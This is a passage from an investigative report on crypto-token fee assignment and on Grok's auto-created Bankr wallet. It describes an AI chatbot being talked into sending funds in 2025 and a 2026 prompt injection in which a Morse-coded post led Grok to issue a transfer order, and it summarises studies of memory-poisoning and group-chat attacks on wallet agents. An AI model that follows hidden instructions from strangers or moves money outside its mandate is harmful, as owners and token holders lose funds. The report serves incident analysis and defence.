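The clearest evidence of how fees are assigned in practice comes from developers of AI tools. The fees went to their own accounts rather than to an AI's, so these cases fall outside the definition of an unrequested binding, but the mechanism was the same.

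Yegge released Gas Town, which runs 20 to 30 AI coding agents at once, on 1 January 2026. On 13 January a stranger launched a token called $GAS on Bags and directed its fees to him. Crypto Valley Journal reports that Yegge found out from a LinkedIn comment, which said that $49,000 was waiting for him and that a fellow developer, Geoffrey Huntley, had already withdrawn $56,000 from a similar token. On 15 January Yegge published a post welcoming the money. He wrote that he wasn't endorsing buying crypto, "though I am very happy that people are doing it".

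Goedecke thinks this works because a large sum is already waiting when the developer hears about the coin, which makes it easier to put aside questions such as why supporters don't simply donate or what happens to the buyers. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted on DSHR's Blog, guessed that the token's creator gave Yegge the fees to make $GAS seem connected to Gas Town and encourage him to post about it, while keeping a large holding to sell when the price rose. The price did rise from less than one cent to more than four cents when Yegge posted.

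Levine put the token's total value at its peak at about $40 million, while yyctrader, in *GAS Tanks 90% After AI Dev ‘Steps Back’*, gives more than $60 million. On 18 January Yegge wrote that Gas Town needed his full attention and distanced himself from the token, which was soon worth $1.1 million. yyctrader blames the fall on Yegge's announcement, but a timeline by the writer David Gerard, which DSHR's Blog reproduces, shows the token's promoters selling from 16 January onward. Yegge's withdrawal probably sped up a collapse that had already begun. He kept the fees, just under $300,000.

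Huntley devised the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which runs a coding agent repeatedly until it completes a task. When strangers offered him money from a token called $RALPH, he publicly turned it down because the messages sounded like a "scam". He later changed his mind and reported receiving $300,000 in his bank account within a week, some of which he used to buy $RALPH. By yyctrader's figures, the token fell from nearly $50 million to $12 million in a few days. Yegge wrote that he wouldn't have taken the offer he received seriously if Huntley hadn't already accepted his.

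Developers have some reason to take the money. Crypto Valley Journal notes that Huntley received it without giving up a share of his work or answering to investors, and many people who maintain free software earn nothing from it. It also calls the money a windfall rather than a business model. Traders supplied the money, and in the case of $GAS, most of those who bought near the peak price and held on lost nearly everything.

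Other developers refused. When a token appeared with its name, the team behind RedwoodJS, a framework for building web applications, said it did "not endorse crypto", and the token's value fell to almost nothing. The refusal may well have caused the drop, though tokens whose developers had accepted the money were falling over the same days.

Publicly refusing the fees can also draw attention to the token. After Levine joked in his column about an imaginary "Bleebzorx Network", someone launched a token with that name on Bags and assigned the fees to his X account. About $9,500 in fees had built up by the time he wrote about it. According to DSHR's Blog, Levine said he would not collect the money and didn't know how to. He also promised never to mention the token again, because any attention, even from someone calling it dumb, might raise its price.

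Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source AI assistant Clawdbot, refused most firmly. "I will never do a coin," he wrote, according to Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger*. He said he would accept no fees, called any project claiming his involvement a scam, and accused crypto traders of harassing him and damaging his project. A token based on Clawdbot had already launched on Solana, and it lost 96% of its value in a day. Despite his refusal, GitFundMe illustrates its service with a token called $CLAW, whose fees go to the GitHub account of OpenClaw, as Steinberger's project was later renamed.

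Steinberger had a separate problem with stolen names. He renamed Clawdbot to Moltbot under pressure from Anthropic, whose Claude models the old name recalled. He said that "crypto shills" had snatched the renamed project's first X account, and he appealed for help in recovering its GitHub repository. Someone who seizes a handle can promote a token such as $CLAWD as if the project had endorsed it. Fees can be assigned to an account without seizing it, and its owner keeps control and can collect the money. Protos doesn't report that the people who took the handle launched the token or assigned its fees to anyone.

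A seized handle could still complicate fee assignment. Bags looks up recipients by username, and its guide doesn't explain what happens to the fees if a username passes to someone else. Privy's sample code avoids the problem by using the numeric ID, which stays with the original account.

### A comparison with account pre-hijacking

Security researchers had already studied the risks of accounts opened in another person's name. In *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022), Avinash Sudhodanan and Andrew Paverd considered an attacker who knows only a victim's email address, uses it to sign up for a website before the victim does, and then waits for the victim to join.

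Researchers identified five types of attack. In one, the attacker registers with the victim's email address and a password the attacker chooses. When the victim later signs in through a service such as Google, the website merges the two accounts because the email addresses match, but the attacker's password still works. In another, the attacker creates the account and stays logged in. When the victim discovers the account and resets the password, the website fails to end the attacker's session. An attacker can also add a second way in, such as their own phone number, and use it after the victim has taken over the account.

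Sudhodanan and Paverd examined 75 popular services and found that at least 35 were vulnerable to one or more of the attacks at the time. The main cause was that services let people use an account before checking that they controlled the email address. Some of the companies fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them.

A wallet tied to an account name has the same weakness at the start, because it comes into use before anyone has shown that the account's operator wants it. When the operator logs in, it takes over a wallet that strangers have been changing, perhaps by adding tokens it didn't choose and a gift that gives the wallet extra powers. The recovery email on Bankr could give an intruder a second way in, but they would need the X login to set it.

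Name-keyed wallets differ from pre-hijacked accounts in who holds access. A pre-hijacker keeps a password or an open session, while someone who sends tokens to Grok's wallet, or names Yegge as a fee recipient, gets no login or key. A pre-hijacker also has to wait for the victim to use the account, because until then it contains nothing worth stealing. A name-keyed wallet can receive funds and lose them without the operator ever logging in. The websites in the study had made mistakes, whereas Bankr deliberately created wallets automatically.

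The remedy for pre-hijacking would only partly solve this problem. Bankr uses a login to check for control of the X account when someone claims the wallet, but by then the wallet may already have been responding to posts. If Bankr had required that login before acting on any command, strangers could still have sent tokens to Grok's wallet, but Grok's replies could not have sent them out until its operator had logged in.

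## The Grok wallet from March 2025 to May 2026

### DebtReliefBot and sixteen more tokens

A few hours after Grok began answering posts in X's threads, a user called domin asked it to name a token. *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, by mleejr, dates Grok's arrival to the evening of 6 March 2025 and the token to the early hours of 7 March. According to BlockTempo (2025), a Chinese-language crypto news site, domin had also told Bankr to launch the token once Grok answered. Grok proposed the name DebtReliefBot, and Bankr used Clanker to create the token.

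Accounts differ over who launched DRB. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user launched it through Bankr, while mleejr credits two AI agents, Grok and Bankr's bot, acting together. A person thought of the launch and asked for it, but Bankr's software seems to have treated Grok's suggestion as the order, since the creator's fees went to Grok's wallet.

To make the launch possible, someone from Bankr's community sent Grok's wallet 5 million Bankr tokens, worth about $1,600 according to BlockTempo. The fees that followed came close to $1 million by the end of the month.

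The Block counted 17 tokens. Users hoping to profit from Grok's brand got it to name the other 16, often with requests that looked harmless. BlockTempo describes a request for a dog-themed token, which Grok called Pawsome, and another for an official mascot, which became Grokster. Grokster's total value reached $10.3 million and soon fell to $3.6 million. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, leading questions that month also got Grok to suggest "GrokCoin" as the name of its own coin and to supply a contract address, which buyers use to find a token on the blockchain.

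Grok's later posts seem to have pushed up DRB's price. At first the token's total value moved between $1 million and $2.5 million. On 9 March, Grok wrote that DRB was the first token it had proposed, and the value climbed as high as $16.7 million. It then fell by more than 64% and recovered to $15.7 million as Grok posted about DRB again. Grok also described the token as its own creation, made without human involvement, but BlockTempo points out that Bankr had launched it. Peaster puts DRB's peak at $38 million, within three days of its launch. xAI's official account was in effect promoting a token that paid fees into a wallet tied to that account, and buyers could easily have mistaken automatic replies for the company's endorsement.

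### The first loss and the first block

Grok's wallet lost money on its first day. Someone triggered a payout of the Clanker fees it was owed. In a 7 March post that BlockTempo reproduces, Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, wrote that Grok "was swindled out of" the fees after they reached its wallet. Peaster puts the loss at about 4 ETH, probably less than $10,000 at that month's prices, and says a user talked Grok into sending the money.

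In response, Bankr cut Grok off to protect the fees the wallet had yet to receive. "Bankr will no longer be responding to Grok," its founder announced. The decision also helped existing DRB holders, because Grok could no longer launch competing tokens through Bankr. In Peaster's view, this secured DRB's position as the main unofficial Grok token.

Reports give different reasons for the block. On 13 March, The Block presented it as a reaction to the 17 tokens and to doubts about whether Grok could look after its money, without mentioning that Grok had already lost some. ForkLog repeated The Block's version. Peaster and BlockTempo connect the block to the theft, and the founder's post supports them. The founder was therefore commenting on an actual loss when telling The Block that Grok was unfit to manage a wallet.

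### Nearly a million dollars in fees

Grok's wallet kept earning fees after the block, because Clanker pays a token's fees whether or not Bankr answers Grok. According to BlockTempo, each trade of a Clanker token carried a 1% fee, and the token's creator received 40% of that fee, or 0.4% of the amount traded. The Block gives the creator's share as "0.25% of swap fees", which probably means 0.25% of the amount traded. Peaster reported $25 million of DRB trades in one day, which would have earned Grok's wallet $100,000 at the higher rate or $62,500 at the lower one. Amounts of that size are consistent with the totals people were reporting at the time.

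ForkLog (2025) quotes two of these totals, one from the team behind the Base network and one from Bankr's founder.

| When | Fees reported | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 March 2025 | $182,600 | BlockTempo |
| 10 March | Over $200,000 | Base, quoted by ForkLog |
| Three days after the launch | $270,000 | Bankr's founder, quoted by ForkLog |
| 13 March | Over $500,000 | The Block, from blockchain data |
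| Mid-March | Over $600,000 since the block | Peaster |
| 31 March | Close to $1 million | mleejr |

These totals overstate the cash that anyone could have taken out. Clanker pays fees in both currencies in a trading pair, so part of the money was DRB, which would have been harder to sell than the rest, a form of ether. According to mleejr, the wallet held about 1.2% of all DRB by the end of March. mleejr thought xAI could sell the ether without hurting DRB's price.

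Base used the fees for publicity. On 10 March it posted about Grok's "AI-controlled wallet" and said that "AI is owning wallets, making markets, and generating revenue." By then Bankr had stopped responding to Grok, so the chatbot could no longer move the money by posting. Bankr's founder, who had announced the theft three days earlier, was also advertising Grok's earnings and telling people they could launch a coin by writing a message.

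The founder recommended using the money to buy and destroy DRB tokens, which would have benefited the other DRB holders. Peaster left open whether and how X's team would respond. mleejr pointed out that only the X login protected the wallet and asked whether xAI would keep it secure as the balance grew. The concern was sensible, but the attacker in 2026 didn't need the login.

### A rewrite without the block

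The block existed only in Bankr's software, and at some point Bankr rewrote its agent and left the block out. After the loss in May 2026, the founder said the earlier version had contained a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, meant to keep one language model from passing a malicious instruction to another. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto report this, but neither dates the rewrite, so the wallet may have been open to commands from Grok's posts for a few days or for many months.

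Bankr has no good excuse for the omission. It had introduced the rule after a theft from the same wallet and announced it publicly. The money was still in the wallet, visible on a public ledger under one of the best-known names in AI.

Peaster wrote in March 2025 that Bankr was preparing Bankr Club, a program for heavy users, with 1,000 membership NFTs. By May 2026 a Club NFT unlocked more functions for whichever wallet held it, which gave outsiders a new way to expand a wallet's powers by sending it one.

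### The transfer of 4 May 2026

Most accounts of the second loss say that the attacker first sent Grok's wallet one of these NFTs. They include BeInCrypto's report and *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), an article on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker "identified" an NFT in the wallet beforehand, and does not say who sent it. Both versions could be true if the attacker had sent it some time earlier. If someone else sent it, the attacker used powers that another stranger had given Grok.

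The blockchain should show who sent the NFT and when. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* cites the ledger entry for the later payment, but relies on an X user called Jeremybtc for its account of the NFT. The attacker is still the most likely sender because they had the most to gain.

The NFT's importance is less clear. John and MEXC both say the wallet could make only limited transfers without it. But Grok had sent 4 ETH in March 2025, before Bankr Club existed. Either Bankr had tightened its rules since then, or the NFT mattered less than these reports suggest.

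The attacker then wrote a public post to Grok with a payment instruction hidden in it. MEXC and CryptoSlate both describe Morse code, and CryptoSlate adds that the attacker may have used other tricks to break up the text. The attacker later deleted the post, so CryptoSlate couldn't examine it. John lists Morse code only as one technique known from similar attacks. MEXC gives a rough version of the wording, but it comes from Grok's answers to people who asked about the message later, which are poor evidence of what the deleted post contained.

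Grok replied with a readable version that tagged Bankr's bot. According to MEXC, the attacker had asked Grok to translate the message directly to the bot, in which case Grok did an ordinary translation and may have processed the payment order only as text. BeInCrypto instead describes an instruction to authorize a large payment. That would be a more serious failure of the model, because the attacker would have persuaded Grok to approve the payment. CryptoSlate supports MEXC's account, describing Grok as a "helpful decoder". Bankr's explanation, that the attack got Grok "to issue a transfer instruction", is consistent with both accounts.

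Bankr's bot carried out the order and reported on X that it had sent 3 billion DRB, worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them almost immediately and deleted the X account within minutes. DRB's price crashed and then recovered. MEXC reports that the attacker sold through LBank, an exchange where very few people were trading DRB, so the sale probably brought in less than the tokens' estimated value.

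### The return of the money and the missing fifth

Bankr's founder announced that 80% of the funds had come back. At BeInCrypto's valuation of $174,000, that would be about $139,000, leaving $35,000 missing. But MEXC reported on the day of the transfer that Grok's wallet had received all of the money, converted into ether and USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The founder's figure is more credible, because Bankr had good reason to report a full recovery if there had been one. A journalist working quickly could easily have mistaken a large payment into the wallet for the whole amount.

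The 80% figure could refer either to the value of the tokens when they left the wallet or to the money the attacker got for them, which may have been much less. BeInCrypto also reports that the funds went back to Bankr, while MEXC reports that they went to Grok's wallet.

People also disagreed about why the attacker had kept the rest. CryptoSlate reported that some of the DRB was an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole affair theft and said the attacker had offered to return 80% only after community members got hold of his personal details. The attacker's behavior supports the task force, because he sold the tokens and deleted the account, while a researcher hoping for a reward would normally report the flaw and keep the tokens safe.

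Bankr said it would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. DRB holders had some reason to be involved, since the attacker's sale had briefly crashed the price, but the stolen tokens had been in Grok's wallet. Bankr itself said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls that wallet, so xAI had a better claim to decide what should happen to the money. Neither BeInCrypto nor CryptoSlate mentions xAI as a party to the discussion.

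Bankr also put a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed other customers to its optional security settings.

### Grok's posts and xAI's silence

John writes that Grok "confirmed the incident on X" and quotes its statement that such tools "still need tighter safeguards". The statement came from the chatbot that had just posted a payment order for a stranger. xAI's staff had used the account for a company statement in July 2025, but nothing in John's article indicates that they wrote this post. The post is therefore not evidence that xAI had confirmed the loss or agreed with Bankr about who controlled the wallet.

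John, BeInCrypto and CryptoSlate quote nobody from xAI. Their information about the company's part in the case, including the claim that it had no administrator for the wallet, comes from Bankr. xAI may have stayed silent because it regarded the wallet as Bankr's problem, because its lawyers worried that any comment would sound like a claim to the money, or because it was preparing to take the wallet over. None of these reasons explains why xAI would leave Grok free to discuss the incident in public, but the company may not have thought about that.

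### The breach of 14 other wallets

On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after Grok's loss, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, the company had first flagged reports of compromised wallets and halted transactions as a precaution. In a post reproduced in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), it promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds". Bankr had offered only a discussion about the missing fifth of Grok's money.

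The size of the loss is uncertain. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, found three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere. The Cryptonomist (2026) puts the victims' losses at $150,000. The average loss per wallet was about $31,000 if all $440,000 came from Bankr's customers, and under $11,000 if The Cryptonomist's total is correct.

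Yu thought the attacker had probably deceived Bankr's AI agent by exploiting the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, partly through prompt injection. SlowMist lists the same cause in its public database of hacks, but this adds little support because SlowMist is Yu's own firm.

Grok's replies had set off payments only from Grok's own wallet. Yu's remarks, as MetaTrader reports them, don't explain how the same weakness could give access to wallets belonging to 14 other customers. Bankr had also announced a new block on Grok after the theft on 4 May, so an attacker would have needed a way around that block as well as a way to give orders on other people's behalf.

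Bankr's advice to its customers suggests a different cause. According to The Cryptonomist, the company told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones and check their devices. It warned that the attacker might have obtained a private key or a seed phrase, a list of words that wallet software can use to rebuild the key. A prompt injection requires neither. If the attacker had only tricked the bot, Bankr could have protected the remaining money by switching off the bot's access, and customers could have kept their wallets.

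The advice may have been a precaution while Bankr was still investigating. In its post of 19 May, Bankr gave no cause and said it was working through the details. On this evidence, stolen keys are at least as likely as a second trick involving Grok. The breach is therefore weak evidence that a wallet tied to one AI account endangers a platform's other customers.

### How incident databases recorded the events

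The OECD's incident monitor classed the events of March 2025 as a hazard, meaning they could lead to harm but hadn't yet. The monitor gathers news reports automatically, and this entry draws on three from 11 to 13 March. One of them, from The Block, left out the theft of 7 March.

The classification was wrong by the monitor's own standard. Its entry for May 2026 counts the stolen tokens as "a clear harm to property", and the 4 ETH that left Grok's wallet in 2025 were also property. As a result, a developer who looked up the first case would have learned that Grok had created some unauthorized tokens, but not that a stranger had already talked Grok into giving its money away, which was the most useful fact for someone rewriting Bankr's agent.

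The OECD monitor's entry for the May 2026 incident describes the AI's role as "pivotal" and attributes the harm to a malfunction of the AI system, but it assigns no responsibility to a company. "Malfunction" is hard to apply because the entry treats Grok and Bankr's bot together. If Grok only translated a message, it did roughly what the user asked, and the failure was mainly Bankr's decision to let the result move money.

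The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, which is based on two reports, lists Bankr and xAI among the alleged developers of the systems involved. It lists Bankr, crypto service providers in general and the X user who sent the message as alleged deployers. Calling that user a deployer is odd, since a person who tricks a chatbot isn't running it. The entry doesn't list xAI as a deployer, although xAI runs Grok's account.

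The AI Incident Database lists DRB holders and, more broadly, crypto wallet owners among those allegedly harmed. Its description refers to "Grok's wallet" and doesn't mention that Bankr had created the wallet automatically. Someone who knew the case only from this entry could reasonably assume that xAI had given its chatbot a wallet and failed to protect it.

Hua and colleagues classify the transfer differently, as a payment outside the agent's mandate. Under their system, an operator registers a mandate in advance that sets how much an agent may pay and to whom, and software checks each payment against it. The check doesn't depend on whether the attacker used Morse code or how Grok understood the message. But it does require a mandate, and according to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so probably no one could have set one.

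## How a public reply became a payment order

Bankr's bot could get payments from Grok's wallet signed, and it treated the name on a post as proof that the account's owner wanted the payment. Computer scientists call such a program a **confused deputy**. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf.

### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

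The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging notes. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

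The obvious repairs didn't work. Customers had good reasons to save notes in other directories, so the compiler couldn't refuse to write outside a customer's own directory. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. As Hardy saw it, the compiler acted with permissions from two parties and had no way to keep them apart.

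Bankr's bot could spend from many customers' wallets, and it chose the wallet by looking up who had written the post. In May 2026 an attacker chose the amount and the recipient, but the post came from Grok's account. X listed Grok as the post's only author, so the bot couldn't distinguish the person who wanted the payment from the account that would pay for it.

Grok was arguably a confused deputy too, since a stranger used its account's power to spend, but xAI hadn't given it that power. Hardy noted that the compiler's debugging code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when the engineers added the new permission. Similarly, Grok's translation of strangers' messages became dangerous to a wallet when Bankr made Grok's posts work as payment orders. But Tymshare's engineers controlled both the compiler and its permissions, whereas xAI controlled the chatbot and Bankr controlled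 what its posts could do.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, but had none for the billing records. If a payment service worked this way, permission would have to come from the person asking for the payment. A stranger could then spend only their own tokens, even if a chatbot repeated the stranger's request.

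*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents, but a capability wouldn't help if Grok held it and used it whenever a stranger asked. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates protection against confused deputy attacks to information flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input can't affect a protected result. Bankr's arrangement lacked this property, because the attacker's text determined who got the money.

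### What the name on a post proves

Even when an account belongs to a person, a post under its name may not reflect what the owner wants. An intruder may have the login, or the owner may be joking or quoting someone. Still, few other people can make the account post a payment order. If, say, one order in a thousand comes from an intruder or a mistake, a service that trusts the name will be right 99.9% of the time, which may be good enough for a $5 tip.

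Anyone on X can ask Grok for a reply, and none of the reports on the wallet mentions a payment order written by xAI's staff. If the staff never post payment orders, every such order under Grok's name is one xAI didn't want. Better verification of the account wouldn't block these orders, because the posts really do come from Grok.

Bankr already treats a post as weaker proof than a login for some purposes. The same agent handles orders sent through Bankr's website, X, Telegram and a command line. But customers must log in on the website to change a wallet's spending limit, according to Bankr's developer documentation. A post on X can therefore trigger payments up to the limit but can't raise it.

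### Whether a model provider can secure a binding it never asked for

A model provider could argue that it can't prevent this kind of loss, for three reasons:

1. It doesn't know that the binding exists.
2. The model's output is harmless without the binding.
3. The binding platform can change its rules at any time.

xAI could plead ignorance for only about a week, until the press reported on the wallet's fees. Bankr's bot also answered in public on X, xAI's sister company by the end of that month. Perplexity, whose AskPerplexity account runs on a network it doesn't own, would have a harder time spotting something similar. No provider can search for all such wallets, because the link between an address and an account name may exist only in the platform's own database.

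Grok's reply was mostly harmless in itself, since it moved no funds until Bankr's bot acted on it. A provider still has reason to check text that a stranger has disguised, because it may contain an insult or a link to a scam. CryptoSlate suggests that providers decode and classify such text before publishing the reply. The check would have to recognize commands by their meaning, because Bankr accepts orders in ordinary English, such as its sample "swap $50 of ETH to USDC on base". A filter that blocked every sentence like that would also stop Grok from explaining how to use an exchange.

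Bankr's history, especially the rewrite that left out the block on Grok, strongly supports the complaint about changing rules. If xAI had tested the wallet in late March 2025, it would have found that Grok's posts couldn't spend anything, but that result would have been out of date as soon as Bankr rewrote its software. Companies usually choose the outside services they depend on and can ask for notice of changes in a contract, but xAI had no known contract with Bankr.

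Still, a provider can stop its model from addressing known payment bots. xAI would have needed to remove only one tag, @bankrbot, from Grok's replies. According to published accounts, this would have stopped the transfer of May 2026, because Grok's reply tagged the bot. Grok could still have discussed Bankr by name, so users would have lost almost nothing. xAI may have thought that Bankr's own block was enough. But after the first theft, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in the wallet, a second safeguard would have been worth the small effort.

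A list of known bots can't cover bots that xAI has never heard of, and it doesn't work against services that need no tag, such as Simulacrum. A platform could also change its bot's handle, so xAI would have to track each change in products it doesn't use.

Filters that check the meaning of a reply are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Grok receives millions of requests every week, so xAI might not notice 100 unusual ones.

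The argument therefore holds for bindings the provider doesn't know about, but not for a famous one like Grok's. Even in Grok's case, xAI could only make a payment order less likely, while Bankr could limit how much money an order would move.

### What each party could have done

The OECD's summary attributes the May 2026 loss to weaknesses in both wallet permissions and prompt controls. CryptoSlate rightly puts more weight on permissions, because a limit enforced by ordinary software works regardless of how the attacker fooled the model. The limit has to apply before the payment goes out, since blockchain transfers are hard to reverse. Marino and Juels name wallets whose keys a company holds as one of the few places where someone can still intervene. Bankr's software got the transfer signed and could have refused to do so, regardless of who held the key to Grok's wallet.

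The table compares the main options. The last column matters because nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to Bankr.

| Control | Who applies it | Effect on the May 2026 transfer | Works without action by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tags of known payment bots from replies | Model provider | Would have stopped it | No |
| Check decoded text for commands | Model provider | Might have stopped it | No |
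| Ignore orders from chatbot accounts | Binding platform | Would have stopped it | Yes |
| Block spending until the operator claims the wallet | Binding platform | Would have stopped it if xAI had made no claim | Yes |
| Limit the amount | Binding platform | Would have stopped it at $500 | Yes, if on by default |
| Allow only listed recipients | Binding platform and operator | Would have stopped it | Only if an empty list blocks everyone |
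| Ask a logged-in owner to confirm | Binding platform and operator | Would have stopped it | Yes, because no answer means no payment |
| Turn off orders from X replies | Operator, in Bankr's settings | Would have stopped it | No |
| Restrict API keys | Operator, in Bankr's settings | Probably none | No |

For Grok the model provider and the operator are the same company, so the first two rows also depend on xAI.

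After the loss, Bankr's founder recommended several of the optional settings to customers. CryptoSlate lists three. Two restrict API keys, for example by accepting a key only from certain internet addresses, which protects a developer whose key gets stolen. The order for Grok's tokens arrived through a post on X, so these two would probably have made no difference. The third turns off orders from X replies. It would have worked, but only if xAI had logged in to change it.

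An operator who never logs in gets the platform's default settings. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* describes a switch that pauses all payments and a list of permitted recipients, both off by default. This is convenient for customers who signed up to trade, but an unclaimed name-keyed wallet should have the pause on. Its operator hasn't asked to send any money, so it loses nothing if payments stay paused until it logs in.

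Bankr also says that it checks every transaction for prompt injection and unusual patterns. The page is undated, so Bankr may have added these checks after the loss. If they were already running, they missed the order for Grok's tokens.

### Bankr's $500 limit

*Protecting Your Account* lists two spending limits that are on by default. Bankr refuses any single transaction above $500, and any transaction that would take the total for the past 24 hours above $500. These limits would have blocked the transfer of 3 billion DRB.

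The attacker could have tried to take the money in smaller amounts. At $500 a day, moving $174,000 would have taken 348 days and a new payment order from Grok each day, assuming that DRB's price stayed the same and nobody intervened. The first day's transfer would have removed less than 0.3% of the tokens' value. DRB holders were watching Grok's wallet, but an obscure chatbot's wallet might have no one watching it, so a slow theft could succeed there.

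Bankr needs a token's price to apply a limit in dollars. It requests the price from trading services and refuses the transaction if it can't get one, according to its developer documentation. This rule is sensible for wallets that hold many obscure tokens sent by strangers.

The limit probably didn't exist when Grok's wallet lost its tokens. A change to Bankr's developer documentation added the $500 defaults, and the older text beside it covers API keys and separate wallets for agents but no limit for the whole wallet. Gen Agent Trust Hub, which audits add-ons for AI agents, mentions the new defaults on a page indexed on 14 May 2026, ten days after the loss, so they were public by then. CryptoSlate's list of the controls that Bankr's founder recommended after the theft doesn't include a spending limit. Recipient lists for API keys did exist before the loss, since they appear in a copy of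 Bankr's instructions that Open Skill Index indexed on 1 May.

Bankr probably added the limit in response to the theft. The limit might have existed earlier without applying to Grok's wallet, but then Bankr would have had good reason to mention it, because other customers would have wanted to know they were protected.

Before that, Bankr's documentation told developers to keep only a small amount of money in an agent's wallet. This is good advice for someone who funds their own agent, but it was no use for Grok's wallet, which filled up with trading fees from strangers.

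The limit also helps explain the breach of 14 other Bankr wallets on 19 May, in which the average loss was far above $500 by either published estimate. Bankr enforces its limits when it sends a transaction to the blockchain, but a thief with a wallet's private key can send one without Bankr. The losses therefore strengthen the case that keys were stolen, unless some victims had raised their limits or the limits did not yet cover every customer.

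Other companies' defaults show that protection depends on what a limit covers and who sets it. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, limits wallets for AI agents to 100 USDC a month unless the customer sets another amount. That limit would have blocked a $174,000 transfer if it covered DRB, but it counts only USDC and its euro equivalent. Under MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the customer sets a 24-hour limit, and a larger transaction needs a second form of approval. MetaMask asks for the limit when the customer first makes a transaction, so the policy depends on there being a customer to set it.

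### Experiments on agents with wallets

Researchers had carried out a small version of the Grok theft by 2025. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an agent built with the ElizaOS software to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and told it to engage with replies. When one reply asked it to send 0.001 ETH, the agent paid, first in test currency and then in real money.

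The researchers stopped this attack by marking replies as data that the agent shouldn't obey. They then got around the defense by planting false records in the agent's memory. The agent used the same memory on every service, so a message on Discord could redirect a payment that another user requested on X. They also ran a larger test with 135 tasks, 564 attacks and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest model, but planted memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time.

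Although those models are long out of date, the study is still useful because it showed, a year before Grok's larger loss, that a stranger's reply on X could trigger a transfer of an agent's money.

A more recent experiment, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), comes closer to what went wrong at Bankr. It gave an agent called OpenClaw real test accounts for email and chat and a small crypto wallet. It then ran 169 attacks on each of five models, with goals such as stealing files, turning off a firewall or sending crypto to a stranger. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

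All the group-chat attacks succeeded. Each of the five models received 15 of them through WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Three of the 15 asked for a crypto transfer, and even the most resistant model sent the money all three times. Zhao and colleagues traced much of the problem to OpenClaw's software, which passed messages from group members to the model with the same label as messages from the agent's owner. As with Bankr's bot, a stranger's instructions reached the model as if they came from someone with the authority to give them.

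Choosing a better model didn't help with attacks through group chat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but 15 of the 18 successful attacks on it came through group chat. Only three of the 154 attacks through other channels worked. A later model may do better still with emails and documents, but it can't reliably recognize the owner if the software gives strangers the owner's label.

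Zhao and colleagues also tested a defense that screened incoming text and checked each action against fixed rules before the agent carried it out. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack in the set and interrupted only nine of 899 actions in ordinary work. The researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so this is weak evidence that the defense would stop new ones. But the small number of interruptions suggests that an agent can remain useful with checks before payment.

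In *Proof-Gated Signing*, a September 2026 preprint, Ghosh tested a stricter check. Before signing, the guard simulates the transaction to work out how it would change the wallet. It then attaches conditions, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive, and the wallet cancels the whole transaction if they aren't met. This protects against someone changing a price or a contract between the check and the payment.

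The guard allows ordinary trading costs but not gifts to strangers. If $V$ is the value leaving the wallet, apart from approved payments, and $L$ is the loss that those payments don't explain, a transaction must satisfy

$$L \leq 0.03V + \$25.$$

The rule therefore allows an agent that trades $10,000 of tokens to lose up to $325 on the trade. An agent that gives away $174,000 of tokens loses the full amount, while the rule allows a loss of only $5,245. The guard also limits total losses to $5,000 per session and blocks direct payments to people who aren't on an approved list. The transfer from Grok's wallet would have broken several of these rules.

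In 260 scripted scenarios, the guard prevented 131 of 140 harmful outcomes and allowed 117 of 120 legitimate tasks. In all nine failures, an attacker took small amounts over many trades, and the session limit kept each loss below $5,000. Bankr's daily limit would slow such an attacker in the same way. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the success rate may be lower against attacks that someone else designs.

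A plain list of approved recipients did as well against the simplest attacks. In ten scenarios where an agent was about to pay an attacker directly or use a look-alike address, the list stopped all ten payments, while a Claude model that reviewed the same payments stopped six. The theft from Grok's wallet was also a direct payment to an unapproved address, so Bankr could have prevented it without a complicated guard or a second AI model.

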